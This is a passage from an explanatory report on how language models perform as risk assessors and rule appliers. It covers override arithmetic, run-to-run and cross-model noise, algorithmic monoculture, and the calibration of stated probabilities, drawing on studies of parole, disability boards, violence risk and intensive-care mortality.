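Alarming facts could still mislead the models. In a separate experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi raised or lowered the stakes of a scenario without crossing the point at which the profession's rule changes. In the medical confidentiality scenarios, the doctor should have kept the secret in both versions. Ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 percent appropriate to 30 percent. The high-stakes version contained a pseudo-exception, a danger that sounded serious enough to justify telling someone but did not justify it under the profession's own rule.

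The scoring deserves some caution. Three language models graded the answers without knowing which model had written each one, but all three were also among the 12 models tested. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate, with kappa between 0.40 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. No doctor, lawyer, financial adviser or security official checked the scenarios or the reference answers.

### Exceptions to exceptions

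Rules become harder to apply when an exception has exceptions. A licensing rule might require an exam, excuse veterans from it, and then require it again for veterans who have not flown for ten years. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 scenarios with rules like these, drawn from British immigration law, an invented law on certifying spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. The three work at Aethis, a company developing a rule engine to do the same job without a language model, so they have an interest in finding faults in the models.

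In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In all seven errors, it turned down an applicant who qualified through an exemption. When Simpson and colleagues ran those seven scenarios ten more times each, Claude got all 70 answers wrong, so averaging several answers would not have helped.

Simpson and colleagues then prompted Claude to evaluate each exemption independently. This reduced the missed exemptions from seven to four, but Claude also granted 20 exemptions that did not apply, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. The prompt seems to have made Claude more likely to find exceptions but not much better at telling which were real. Similarly, a doctor who calls more patients positive misses fewer sick patients but misdiagnoses more healthy ones. A similar problem may have gone undetected in the company policy study, because most of its cases test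 whether a model grants reasonable exceptions, and few test whether it grants bad ones.

By April most of the seven errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed and nobody had announced an update. Claude got only about 1.5 percent of the spacecraft scenarios wrong. GPT-5.4 also improved, from 96.6 percent to 100 percent on the insurance scenarios, with the same prompt and software. The improvement is welcome, but an agency that had tested the model in March would have been using a different rule in April without knowing it.

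The Aethis engine got all 225 scenarios right, which Simpson and colleagues accept is a consequence of its design. The reference answers come from formally written rules, and the engine carries out such rules. The engine was also significantly more accurate than three leading language models in a more independent test, which used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. Such an engine can apply any exception that someone has written into it, but not a broken-leg exception, which by definition nobody has written in.

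### The arithmetic of overriding

Missed exceptions were more common than false ones in both the professional scenarios and the original spacecraft test. Even so, getting models to look harder for exceptions can easily make their forecasts worse, because most cases are ordinary.

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people. Ten of them are true exceptions, and the formula is wrong about all ten. It is right about 75 percent of the other 990. A judge, human or machine, reviews every prediction and reverses some. The judge catches nine of the ten exceptions but also reverses 5 percent of the other 990 predictions, picking out the formula's errors no better than chance. A more restrained judge catches the same nine and reverses only 1 percent of the rest.

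| | Reverses 5% of ordinary cases | Reverses 1% of ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| **True exceptions corrected** | 9 | 9 |
| **Ordinary cases reversed** | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| **Ordinary errors corrected by luck** | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| **Correct predictions spoiled** | 37.1 | 7.4 |
| **Net change in correct predictions** | about −16 | about +4 |

The judge who reverses 5 percent is good at the task by most standards, and would classify 92.5 percent of cases correctly on a test with equal numbers of exceptions and ordinary cases. The judge still does harm because there are 99 ordinary cases for every exception.

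In general, if *a* is the formula's accuracy on ordinary cases, *N* the number of those cases and *f* the share of them that the judge reverses, then

net change = exceptions caught − *N* × *f* × (2*a* − 1)

If the judge catches nine exceptions and the formula is right 75 percent of the time, the judge breaks even when reversing 1.8 percent of ordinary cases. That limit falls to 1.1 percent if the formula is right 90 percent of the time and rises to 4.5 percent if it is right 60 percent of the time. If exceptions are ten times rarer, at one in 1,000 people, a judge with a 90 percent chance of catching the exception can reverse fewer than two ordinary predictions made by the 75 percent formula before doing more harm than good.

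The error rates for the professional exceptions suggest how a careful model might perform. A model that missed 3.5 percent of true exceptions and reversed 1.3 percent of ordinary predictions would gain about three correct predictions per 1,000. It would reverse about 13 ordinary predictions to find just under ten exceptions, so most of its reversals would concern people who were not exceptions. This estimate is probably optimistic for prison files. The scenarios stated whether the client was unconscious, but a file rarely has enough information to tell whether a sister's support is the kind that keeps a man out of trouble.

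A judge with some skill at spotting ordinary errors can reverse more. In the 5 percent case, the judge breaks even if the formula is wrong for 41 percent of the ordinary people whose predictions the judge reverses, compared with 25 percent of all ordinary people. The formula is wrong for 257.5 of the 1,000 people and right for 742.5. A fact justifies a reversal only if it raises the chance of an error above one half, so it has to be nearly three times as common among people the formula gets wrong as among those it gets right (a likelihood ratio of nearly three). A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a supportive sister, a firm handshake or a moving letter would have to be surprisingly informative to meet it.

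Two considerations can weaken the conclusion. First, counting correct predictions is the wrong test if some mistakes matter more than others. The judge who reverses 5 percent of ordinary cases gets about 25 more ordinary people wrong and nine more exceptions right, which is worthwhile if a mistake about an exception is more than 2.75 times as bad as an ordinary one. Second, a judge who works with probabilities can adjust a forecast slightly instead of reversing it. A judge who thinks the sister probably helps a little can lower a forecast from 30 percent to 27 and lose little accuracy if the sister turns out not to matter.

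### When assessors overrule a score

Correctional agencies often allow staff to overrule a risk score, and some researchers have checked the results against later offences. *The Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism and an Exploration of the Professional Override* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) covers offenders in Ontario, where assessors could change the risk level from a standard inventory. They mostly raised it, especially for sexual offenders, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) reports a similar loss of accuracy in the US federal system, where nearly all the changes also raised the risk level.

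Given the arithmetic, this is the expected result when people overrule a score too readily. The one-sidedness also suggests that some assessors may raise a sexual offender's level because they want closer supervision in case of a very harmful new offence, even if they don't believe he is likely to offend again. A study that compares the changed level with later offences treats every change as a forecast. To tell the two motives apart, assessors would have to record the probability of a new offence and the recommended level of supervision separately.

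### The missing experiment

None of this research shows whether a language model can improve a formula's forecasts by overruling some of them. The legal experiments have no outcomes to check judgments against, and the studies of policies and professional rules measure agreement with people or documents. The parole study did have outcomes, but GPT-5 and the formula made their forecasts separately. Mallari and colleagues came closer by adding the COMPAS score to their prompts, but the rest of each prompt came from recorded facts and included no "broken leg", meaning a rare fact that would justify overruling the score.

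The experiment would need people whose outcomes are known, a formula's forecast for each of them, and a free-text file on each with facts that the formula doesn't use. The language model would read the forecast and the file, then either accept the forecast or overrule it and name the fact that justified the change. With yes-or-no forecasts, researchers would check whether more than half of the model's reversals were right. Parole officers could do the same task with the same files, so that researchers could compare their overrides with the model's.

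A control would help show where any gain came from. For some people, researchers could swap in the file of someone else with the same forecast and the same recorded facts. If the model overruled the formula just as successfully with the wrong files, its success could not come from anything particular to the person. It might come instead from a general pattern, such as that formulas of this kind tend to overestimate the risk of older men.

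Researchers could group the reversals by the fact cited, such as a serious illness, a job offer or a supportive relative, and count how many in each group were right. A group would contain useful exceptions if more than half of its reversals were right, and pseudo-exceptions if fewer than half were. Researchers would also have to rerun each file without the cited fact to check that the fact had caused the reversal.

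The study would have to be large, because a cautious model seldom overrules a forecast. If its reversals were right 60 percent of the time, researchers would need about 190 of them for a four-in-five chance of telling that rate from 50 percent. A model that overrules one forecast in ten would need about 1,900 files, and one that overrules one in fifty would need about 9,500. The 113 parole hearings would yield about 11 reversals at the higher rate and two at the lower.

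## Disability and violence-risk assessments repeated by models and experts

Experts do worse than formulas partly because they see too many exceptions and partly because they are inconsistent. A psychologist who puts a man's risk at 30 percent today might say 45 if the same file came back in a month. The man hasn't changed, so the difference can only make the forecasts worse. This inconsistency is the main reason Goldberg's formulas outperformed most of the psychologists they imitated.

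A language model with fixed weights should have most of a formula's consistency, although random sampling and rounding can still change its answers. A different choice of model or prompt wording might also have produced a different forecast.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgments into three kinds. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, gives an example of each. Level noise is variation in judges' averages, as when some judges give longer sentences than others for bank robberies. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, as when an insurance company's underwriters recommend different prices for the same policy. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently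 on different days.

All three have counterparts in language models. The table gives invented risk estimates, in percent.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| **Model 1, run again** | 26 | 37 | 57 | 40 |
| **Model 2** | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| **Model 3** | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The difference between Model 1's two runs is occasion noise, which in a language model is run-to-run noise. Model 2 ranks the patients as Model 1 does but scores each one ten points higher, which is level noise. Model 3 has the same average as Model 1 but rates A riskier than B, which is pattern noise. A researcher has to run each model several times to distinguish a lasting disagreement like Model 3's from a chance difference between two runs. Rewording the prompt can raise every score or reorder the patients, just as changing the judge can.

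Level noise between models can be large. In *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness in several settings, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 19 percent of a set of résumés, while DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama models accepted about half of them. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39 percent of résumés. That figure includes both level and pattern noise, because one of the three, GPT-5.1, gave higher marks on average.

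Human judgments are noisy too. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance and that the rest is noise.

### Who needs constant care

In Poland, disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because of a very limited ability to live independently. People call this question "point 7", after its number on the disability certificate. A yes can bring significant support, which matters a great deal to a parent who has given up paid work to provide the care. Boards sometimes have less than ten minutes for an assessment.

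*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, August 2026) compared 18 physicians and 17 psychologists with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts and models read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, rated each person's functioning from 1 (significantly impaired) to 5 (very good), and answered point 7 with yes or no. Each expert judged ten cases. Each model judged two versions of every case, 20 in all, three times.

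The two versions differed in features that were irrelevant to the judgments. In some cases, one version put the person's difficulties at the beginning and the other spread them evenly through the text, to test for anchoring, the tendency to give early information too much weight. In other cases the text stayed the same, but the person in the attached photograph looked either distressed or neutral to happy, to test whether assessors would treat a distressed face as a sign of severe disability. Neither change significantly affected the experts' or the models' judgments. Wodziński and colleagues caution that the changes may have been too subtle and that both samples were small.

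Wodziński and colleagues were more concerned about a mismatch between the two answers. People who function less well should presumably get a yes more often, but the functioning ratings were not significantly related to the number of yes answers for either experts or models. The researchers conclude that both groups judged inconsistently.

That may be too harsh. The comparison appears to use each assessor's total number of yes answers, which would not show whether the yes answers went to the right people. Suppose two physicians give ten people identical functioning ratings, but one says yes to the three lowest and the other to the six lowest. Each physician is perfectly consistent, but their totals differ. The sample is also too small to rule out a real relationship. With 35 experts, a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .46 or higher.

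Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly but differed on point 7. On average, physicians answered yes in 3.7 cases out of ten and psychologists in 5.4. The models averaged 3.6. Interviews suggested that the two professions differed because they interpreted the law's term "basic life needs" differently. Most physicians took it to mean things like getting out of bed, eating and dressing, while most psychologists also included emotional and social needs and communication. The models' definitions mostly resembled the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6's definition did include communication, but this did not increase its number of yes answers.

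This is level noise with a likely cause, so the ministry could probably reduce it by defining the phrase. An agency could also put a broader definition in a model's prompt, though Wodziński and colleagues did not test that.

The statistical tests also overcount the models. The reported figures fit a count of 42 model assessors, which would be seven models, each counted six times (three runs on two sets of ten cases). But three runs of Claude should count as one assessor, just as one psychologist working on three different days would. The finding that models answered yes less often than psychologists rests on only seven models, so it is less certain than its p-value of .003 suggests.

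On a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, the models averaged 41 points out of 45 and the experts averaged 29. The scores were unrelated to how consistently the models or experts judged, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model assesses people carefully.

### Swiss psychiatrists and real claimants

*The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 280 assessments of 55 people who had claimed disability benefits in Switzerland, and compared each person's functioning with the final decision. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and three others watched a video of the interview. All four rated the claimant's limitations and then estimated how much work the person could still do, from 0 to 100 percent.

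Here the two judgments were loosely related. The ratings of limitations explained 38 percent of the variance in the estimates of work capacity. The instructions defined a "mild" limitation as one that does not affect work, but claimants whose limitations averaged "mild" received estimates from 5 to 100 percent.

The estimates of work capacity had a reliability of 0.45. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between the people rated, so 1 means no noise and 0 means only noise. The measurement error that Kunz and colleagues report implies that two psychiatrists assessing the same claimant would differ by more than 60 percentage points in one case in 20. More intensive training barely helped. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, the project's main paper, gives a reliability of 0.43 for the psychiatrists with limited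 training and 0.44 for those with more.

A language model doesn't have to be very consistent to improve on that. But consistency is useful only if the assessments it repeats for each claimant are reasonably accurate.

### Violence risk under a common guide

Clinicians who assess the risk of violence often use structured professional judgment, a compromise between clinical and actuarial methods. A guide lists risk factors that research has linked to violence, and the assessor codes each one. The assessor then makes the final judgment, taking into account anything unusual about the case. In terms of Sawyer's grid, the guide makes data collection more mechanical but leaves the combination of data clinical. The assessor can therefore allow for a real exception, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg, but can also allow for a pseudo-exception.

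The best-known guide is the HCR-20, short for Historical Clinical Risk Management-20. It has ten historical factors, which hardly change, and five clinical and five future risk-management factors, which can change with treatment. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* describes the second version, in which the assessor scores each factor 0 if it is absent, 1 if it may be present and 2 if it is present. The assessor then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high.

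In a 2025 meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues found that total scores on risk assessment tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgments did. This supports adding up the factors, but it doesn't show that the assessor's final judgment improves on the sum. Silva (2020), in *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, complains that British forensic services have turned a helpful checklist into a "prophetic tool", despite its limited usefulness and the difficulty of predicting rare events.

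In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), human experts and language models assessed synthetic case vignettes using the third version of the HCR-20. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did. They also gave higher overall risk scores, emphasised offenders' histories and often recommended more intensive management. The experts paid more attention to recent improvements and the prospects for rehabilitation.

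The patients were invented, so nobody can check which group was more accurate. The models' emphasis has some merit, since criminal history and age predict reoffending fairly well in large samples, but it makes a patient's progress count for less. Suppose a patient scores 16 out of 20 for history, and treatment reduces his score on the other items from 14 out of 20 to 4. His total falls from 75 percent of the maximum to 50. If an assessor gives history double weight, his total falls only from 77 percent to 60, and he may stay in a secure hospital longer.

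The models' agreement is also limited support for their scores, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learned from much of the same public text, whereas two experts trained in different hospitals may share few habits. If the text the models share makes people with a violent past seem more dangerous than they are, all three could give scores that are too high by similar amounts.

### Thirty answers about the same caller

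Many researchers have measured a model's noise by submitting the same case repeatedly. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) used Mixtral-8x7B, a now old model, to check 100 transcripts from a German crisis text line for young people for 16 suicide risk factors. A scoring rule converted the answers into one of four risk levels. They ran each transcript 30 times for every combination of three prompts and three temperatures. Four counsellors from the service also rated each transcript.

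With a plain prompt at temperature zero, the model was perfectly consistent about who was at high or very high risk. The counsellors' agreement on the same decisions was 0.63 and 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the model identified only 5 percent of the people whom the majority of counsellors had placed at high risk, and 6 percent of those they had placed at very high risk. These percentages already come from a majority vote over the model's 30 runs, so more repetition would not have helped.

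Adding worked examples to the prompt made far more difference, raising the figures to 48 and 31 percent with almost no loss of consistency. A third prompt, with instructions to reason step by step, made the model's answers much noisier at higher temperatures. Its reliability in identifying low-risk cases fell from 0.97 at temperature 0 to 0.61 at temperature 1.

Rewording mattered much less in an earlier study of emergency triage, which *Toward Clinical Generative AI* summarises. The researchers gave ChatGPT 61 patient descriptions with each of six prompts and repeated every combination 30 times, for a total of 10,980 queries. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 21 percent of the variation in urgency scores, and changing the prompt accounted for only 4 percent. ChatGPT gave the right score 47.5 percent of the time. More detailed prompts made it slightly more consistent but not significantly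 more accurate. The effect of a new prompt evidently depends on what it adds. Framing also affected scores in the audit of psychiatric profiles.

Newer models are more consistent, though not perfectly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models twice on the same 150 questions about respiratory problems. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94 percent of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85 percent with Grok 4.1. Major contradictions about how urgently someone needed care were rarer, occurring on two, five and eight questions respectively.

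Small changes in scores can still have large effects when there is a cutoff. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes seven identical runs on 572 CVs, in which up to 18 percent of the shortlist changed with GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30 percent with GPT-6 Luna. This happened partly because the models scored coarsely, so many candidates tied at the cutoff. If 40 people tie for the last ten places, a change of one point is enough to move someone on or off the shortlist. The employer couldn't have set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation, because the versions that reason before answering accept only the default setting.

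### What averaging five runs achieves

The usual remedy for run-to-run noise is to ask several times and average the answers. Suppose a model's single answers about a group of patients have a reliability of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome. If the variance of the single answers is 100, then 64 comes from stable differences in how the model scores the patients and 36 is noise. Averaging five independent runs divides the noise by five, to 7.2, and leaves the 64 unchanged. The reliability of the average is

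64 / (64 + 7.2) = 0.90

The correlation with the outcome also rises. The noise had no relationship to the outcome, so removing it leaves the covariance (the unscaled measure of how answers and outcomes vary together) as it was. But the standard deviation of the answers falls from 10 to 8.44, the square root of 71.2. The new correlation is

0.40 × 10 / 8.44 = 0.47

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the outcome |
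|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Five runs therefore achieve about three quarters of the possible gain, and the next 15 add very little. A gain of 0.07 is worth having, and is the same increase Goldberg got by averaging his 29 psychologists. If a model's single answers are already very reliable, as Mixtral's were at temperature zero, there is almost no random variation for averaging to remove.

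Averaging can't correct an error that is present in every run. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias with a team whose shots cluster away from the bull's-eye. More shots would locate the cluster's centre more precisely, but wouldn't bring it closer to the bull's-eye.

Suppose a prompt that stresses public safety makes every risk score ten points too high. The model also misjudges individual patients, typically by eight points, and repeats these errors in every run. Random variation between runs is typically another six points. The average squared error of a single answer is 10² + 8² + 6², or 200, so the typical error is about 14 points. Averaging five runs reduces only the last term, from 36 to 7.2, which lowers the typical error to about 13 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 12.8.

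As with the padded profiles, an agency could use past outcomes to correct the ten-point bias but not the recurring errors about individuals. Averaging over several prompts or models can reduce those errors, but only to the extent that the prompts or models make different errors.

Different models often make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on written work that a specialised grading model had marked wrongly with great confidence. The language models repeated its wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been unrelated. That figure is extreme because it covers only the grading model's most confident errors. Across all its errors, the language models' rate of repeating the wrong answer was mostly 19 to 34 percentage points higher than if their errors had been unrelated. If seven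 models' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, averaging all seven models' judgments reduces error only as much as averaging those of one and a half independent judges would.

### The same mistake for everyone

If one model replaces all the assessors, level and pattern noise disappear because there is no second judge to disagree with, but the habits that caused the noise remain. A psychologist who wrongly thinks cheerful patients are hiding something may misjudge a few hundred people over a career, and her colleagues will make different mistakes. If a model with the same habit assesses millions of people, it will misjudge all the cheerful ones in the same way.

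Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) says the errors of institutions that use the same model become "perfectly correlated". Run-to-run noise and different prompts would weaken the correlation somewhat. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

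Suppose 10,000 people deserve support mainly because they have great difficulty communicating, and any assessor wrongly refuses 20 percent of them. If all 2,000 appeal to someone whose errors are independent of the first assessor's, that person will also refuse 400 of them. If the same model decides both times, and its errors come from interpreting "basic life needs" as eating and dressing, it will refuse nearly all 2,000 again. A single decision has a 20 percent error rate in both systems, but about five times as many people end up without support when the same model decides the appeal.

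Switching to another company's model may not avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites hiring research in which every model rejected some of the same applicants.

One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can fix it for everybody. In the Swiss project, even extra training did not get 40 psychiatrists to agree, whereas an agency can add a definition to a prompt in an afternoon. But someone has to notice the error first. In the Polish study, the two readings of "basic life needs" became apparent because psychologists said yes more often than physicians. If a single model had decided every case, there would have been no such difference to investigate.

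## Whether stated probabilities match what happens

Averaging a model's answers makes them steadier, but the average can still overstate or understate a risk. Suppose a model estimates the chance of relapse for each of 300 patients, and the clinic later records who relapsed.

| Model's estimate | Patients | Relapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 70 |

The ranking is good, with an AUC of 0.78, about the same as the New York parole formula's. But of the 100 patients with an estimate of 70 percent, only 40 relapsed. A clinic that admits everyone with an estimated risk above 50 percent would admit 200 patients, though only the 100 in the bottom row had an observed relapse rate that high. The average squared error is 0.237, hardly better than the 0.240 from giving all 300 patients the overall rate of 40 percent. Replacing the estimates with the observed rates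 of 10, 40 and 70 percent would lower the error to 0.180.

Researchers usually measure such gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort people into bins by estimate, often ten of them, and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of people who had the outcome. The ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of people in each bin. Here the differences are 20, 30 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.23. A forecast of 40 percent for everyone would have an ECE of zero, so the ECE means little without the AUC. Studies more often report the AUC without calibration. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies of clinical language models focus on ranking and give little attention to calibration.

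### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, which works in any chatbot. The model then writes "70%" the same way it writes any other text.

Researchers can also ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.56 and "no" has 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the model's estimated risk is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24), or 70 percent. This requires access to the token probabilities, which chat apps don't normally show.

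The remaining method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. If the model answers immediately at a temperature of 1, the share of yes answers is only a rough estimate of the token probability for yes. With ten runs and a token probability of 0.70, the estimate is typically off by about 14 percentage points. The share also depends on the temperature, and at 0.5 its expected value would be 84 percent.

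Counts and token probabilities both measure how likely the model is to answer yes, which may not match how often such patients relapse. Having the model reason first can make the match worse. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to predict deaths in hospital among 3,228 patients. The probability of the model's preferred answer varied between 0.5 and 1 when it answered at once, but never fell below 0.9998 when it reasoned first. In 72 percent of cases the reasoning ended in a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer token repeated it. Counting ten reasoned answers per patient restored some variation, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.24.

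### Incomes in the US census

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, ran the first large comparison of stated numbers and token probabilities on data about people. They gave 17 language models descriptions of respondents to a US Census Bureau survey. The main task was to predict, from ten facts such as age and occupation, whether each of 160,000 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared the language models with a gradient-boosted model trained on 1.5 million other people.

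Several of the language models had both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated number | AUC, token probabilities | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B, base** | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| **Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned** | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
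| **Mixtral 8x22B, base** | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| **Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned** | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| **GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned** | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| **Gradient-boosted model** | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

Token probabilities were poorly calibrated in both the base and instruction-tuned models. The base models' probabilities clustered too closely around 0.5, while the tuned models' were often near 0 or 1, even when the facts provided were nearly useless for prediction. In one test, Cruz and colleagues started with only a person's place of birth and race, then added facts two at a time. At every step, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version of Mixtral 8x7B and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned version.

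Asking for a number improved calibration for most of the instruction-tuned models but made their rankings slightly worse. GPT-4o mini's ECE of 0.05 is quite good. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five census tasks, but it was a different model each time, so nobody could have picked it without checking predictions against the actual outcomes.

Training that rewards only right answers is one likely cause of the extreme probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of people with certain facts earn over $50,000, and a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering yes 60 percent of the time scores 0.52 points on average (0.6² + 0.4²), while always answering yes scores 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning with such rewards is known to worsen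 calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which also favours confident guessing.

### Exam questions and patients

Base models do better in later work. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that even small ones are well calibrated when they answer directly, and that further training or a chain of thought can make their calibration worse. But those tests use questions with a correct answer. They measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, not whether the risk of death it gives a patient matches the death rate among similar patients at the same hospital.

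A model can be well calibrated on exam questions but poorly calibrated when predicting patients' outcomes. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a fairly small model that returns probabilities without writing any text. Its ECE was between 0.03 and 0.06 on medical exam questions and published cases, but 0.29 on deaths in hospital, despite an AUC of 0.93. Lee and colleagues had trained the model further on notes from the test patients' hospital, which may have raised the AUC somewhat but makes the poor calibration more striking.

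*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the census work to 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance. With token probabilities, the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On many tasks the estimates were too high or too low across the whole range, as in the relapse example, which is a simpler error than overconfidence. The models had apparently learned which facts go with the outcome but not how common the outcome is.

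### Strokes in intensive care

Newer models than those in the census study still give probabilities that are hard to take literally. For *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to estimate the risk of death for 435 intensive-care patients in Taiwan with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 died. ChatGPT received a single table with 18 facts about each patient and returned a number between 0 and 1 for each patient. A gradient-boosted model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals received the same facts.

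Kuo and colleagues tested four prompts. For each, they measured the AUC, the error rates at a cutoff of 0.5, and the cutoff that maximized the sum of sensitivity (the share of deaths correctly predicted) and specificity (the share of survivors correctly predicted to survive). The two middle columns below are approximate values calculated from their error rates.

| | AUC | Patients at 50% or more | Share of them who died | Best cutoff |
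|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained model** | 0.91 | 67 | 75% | 0.16 |
| **ChatGPT, plain prompt** | 0.87 | 237 | 35% | 0.86 |
| **ChatGPT, with examples** | 0.86 | 301 | 28% | 0.86 |
| **ChatGPT, step by step** | 0.87 | 200 | 39% | 0.88 |
| **ChatGPT, examples and step by step** | 0.86 | 192 | 40% | 0.74 |

Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis and caution that their results are not direct evidence of miscalibration, but that seems too modest. If every patient in a group has a stated risk of at least 50 percent, about half or more of them should die, but far fewer did under every prompt.

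The best cutoffs also suggest that the trained model was better calibrated than ChatGPT. If forecasts are calibrated, the cutoff that maximises sensitivity plus specificity equals the overall death rate, because a forecast of that value is equally common among patients who died and patients who survived. The death rate was 0.20. The trained model's best cutoff was close to that, at 0.16, while ChatGPT's were between 0.74 and 0.88.

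In ChatGPT's favour, Kuo and colleagues describe the number they requested as a "relative" likelihood, which fits a ranking better than a risk. Also, the prompts with examples only showed patients who died, which probably explains why ChatGPT put 301 of the 435 patients at 50 percent or more when given the plain version of the prompt with examples. But a doctor who treats every patient with a stated risk of at least 50 percent would still have treated about 100 more patients with one prompt than with another.

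### Asking for several estimates

Averaging independent runs reduces noise. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests a faster alternative, requesting several estimates in one answer. One example asks how likely it is that a keen birdwatcher is a lorry driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. When the prompt requested one number, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent. When it requested five with weights, the model gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, for a weighted average of 1.9 percent. The five numbers are variations on a single estimate, because each depends on the ones the model has already written.

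Four other models then solved problems whose correct probability follows from given figures. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | Updating on evidence by Bayes' rule | Combining two groups' success or failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| **One estimate** | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| **Step-by-step arithmetic** | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| **Several estimates** | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| **Several estimates with weights** | 10.5 | 2.1 |

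Asking for several estimates worked worse than asking for one on the first kind of problem and much better on the second. Asking for weights made the results worse on both. Doing the arithmetic step by step worked best by far, but these problems supplied every figure needed. A prisoner's file doesn't include the rate at which men with supportive sisters violate parole, and a model can't find that rate by working step by step.

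### Sixty simulated readmissions out of 100

Researchers at some hospitals use models related to language models, trained on millions of health records, to generate a patient's possible future as a list of diagnoses, drugs and admissions. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains how these simulated futures are turned into a risk estimate. If the model generates 100 futures for one patient, for example, and 60 include a readmission, the estimated risk is 60 percent. That estimate matches the real risk only if simulated patients return to hospital as often as real ones do.

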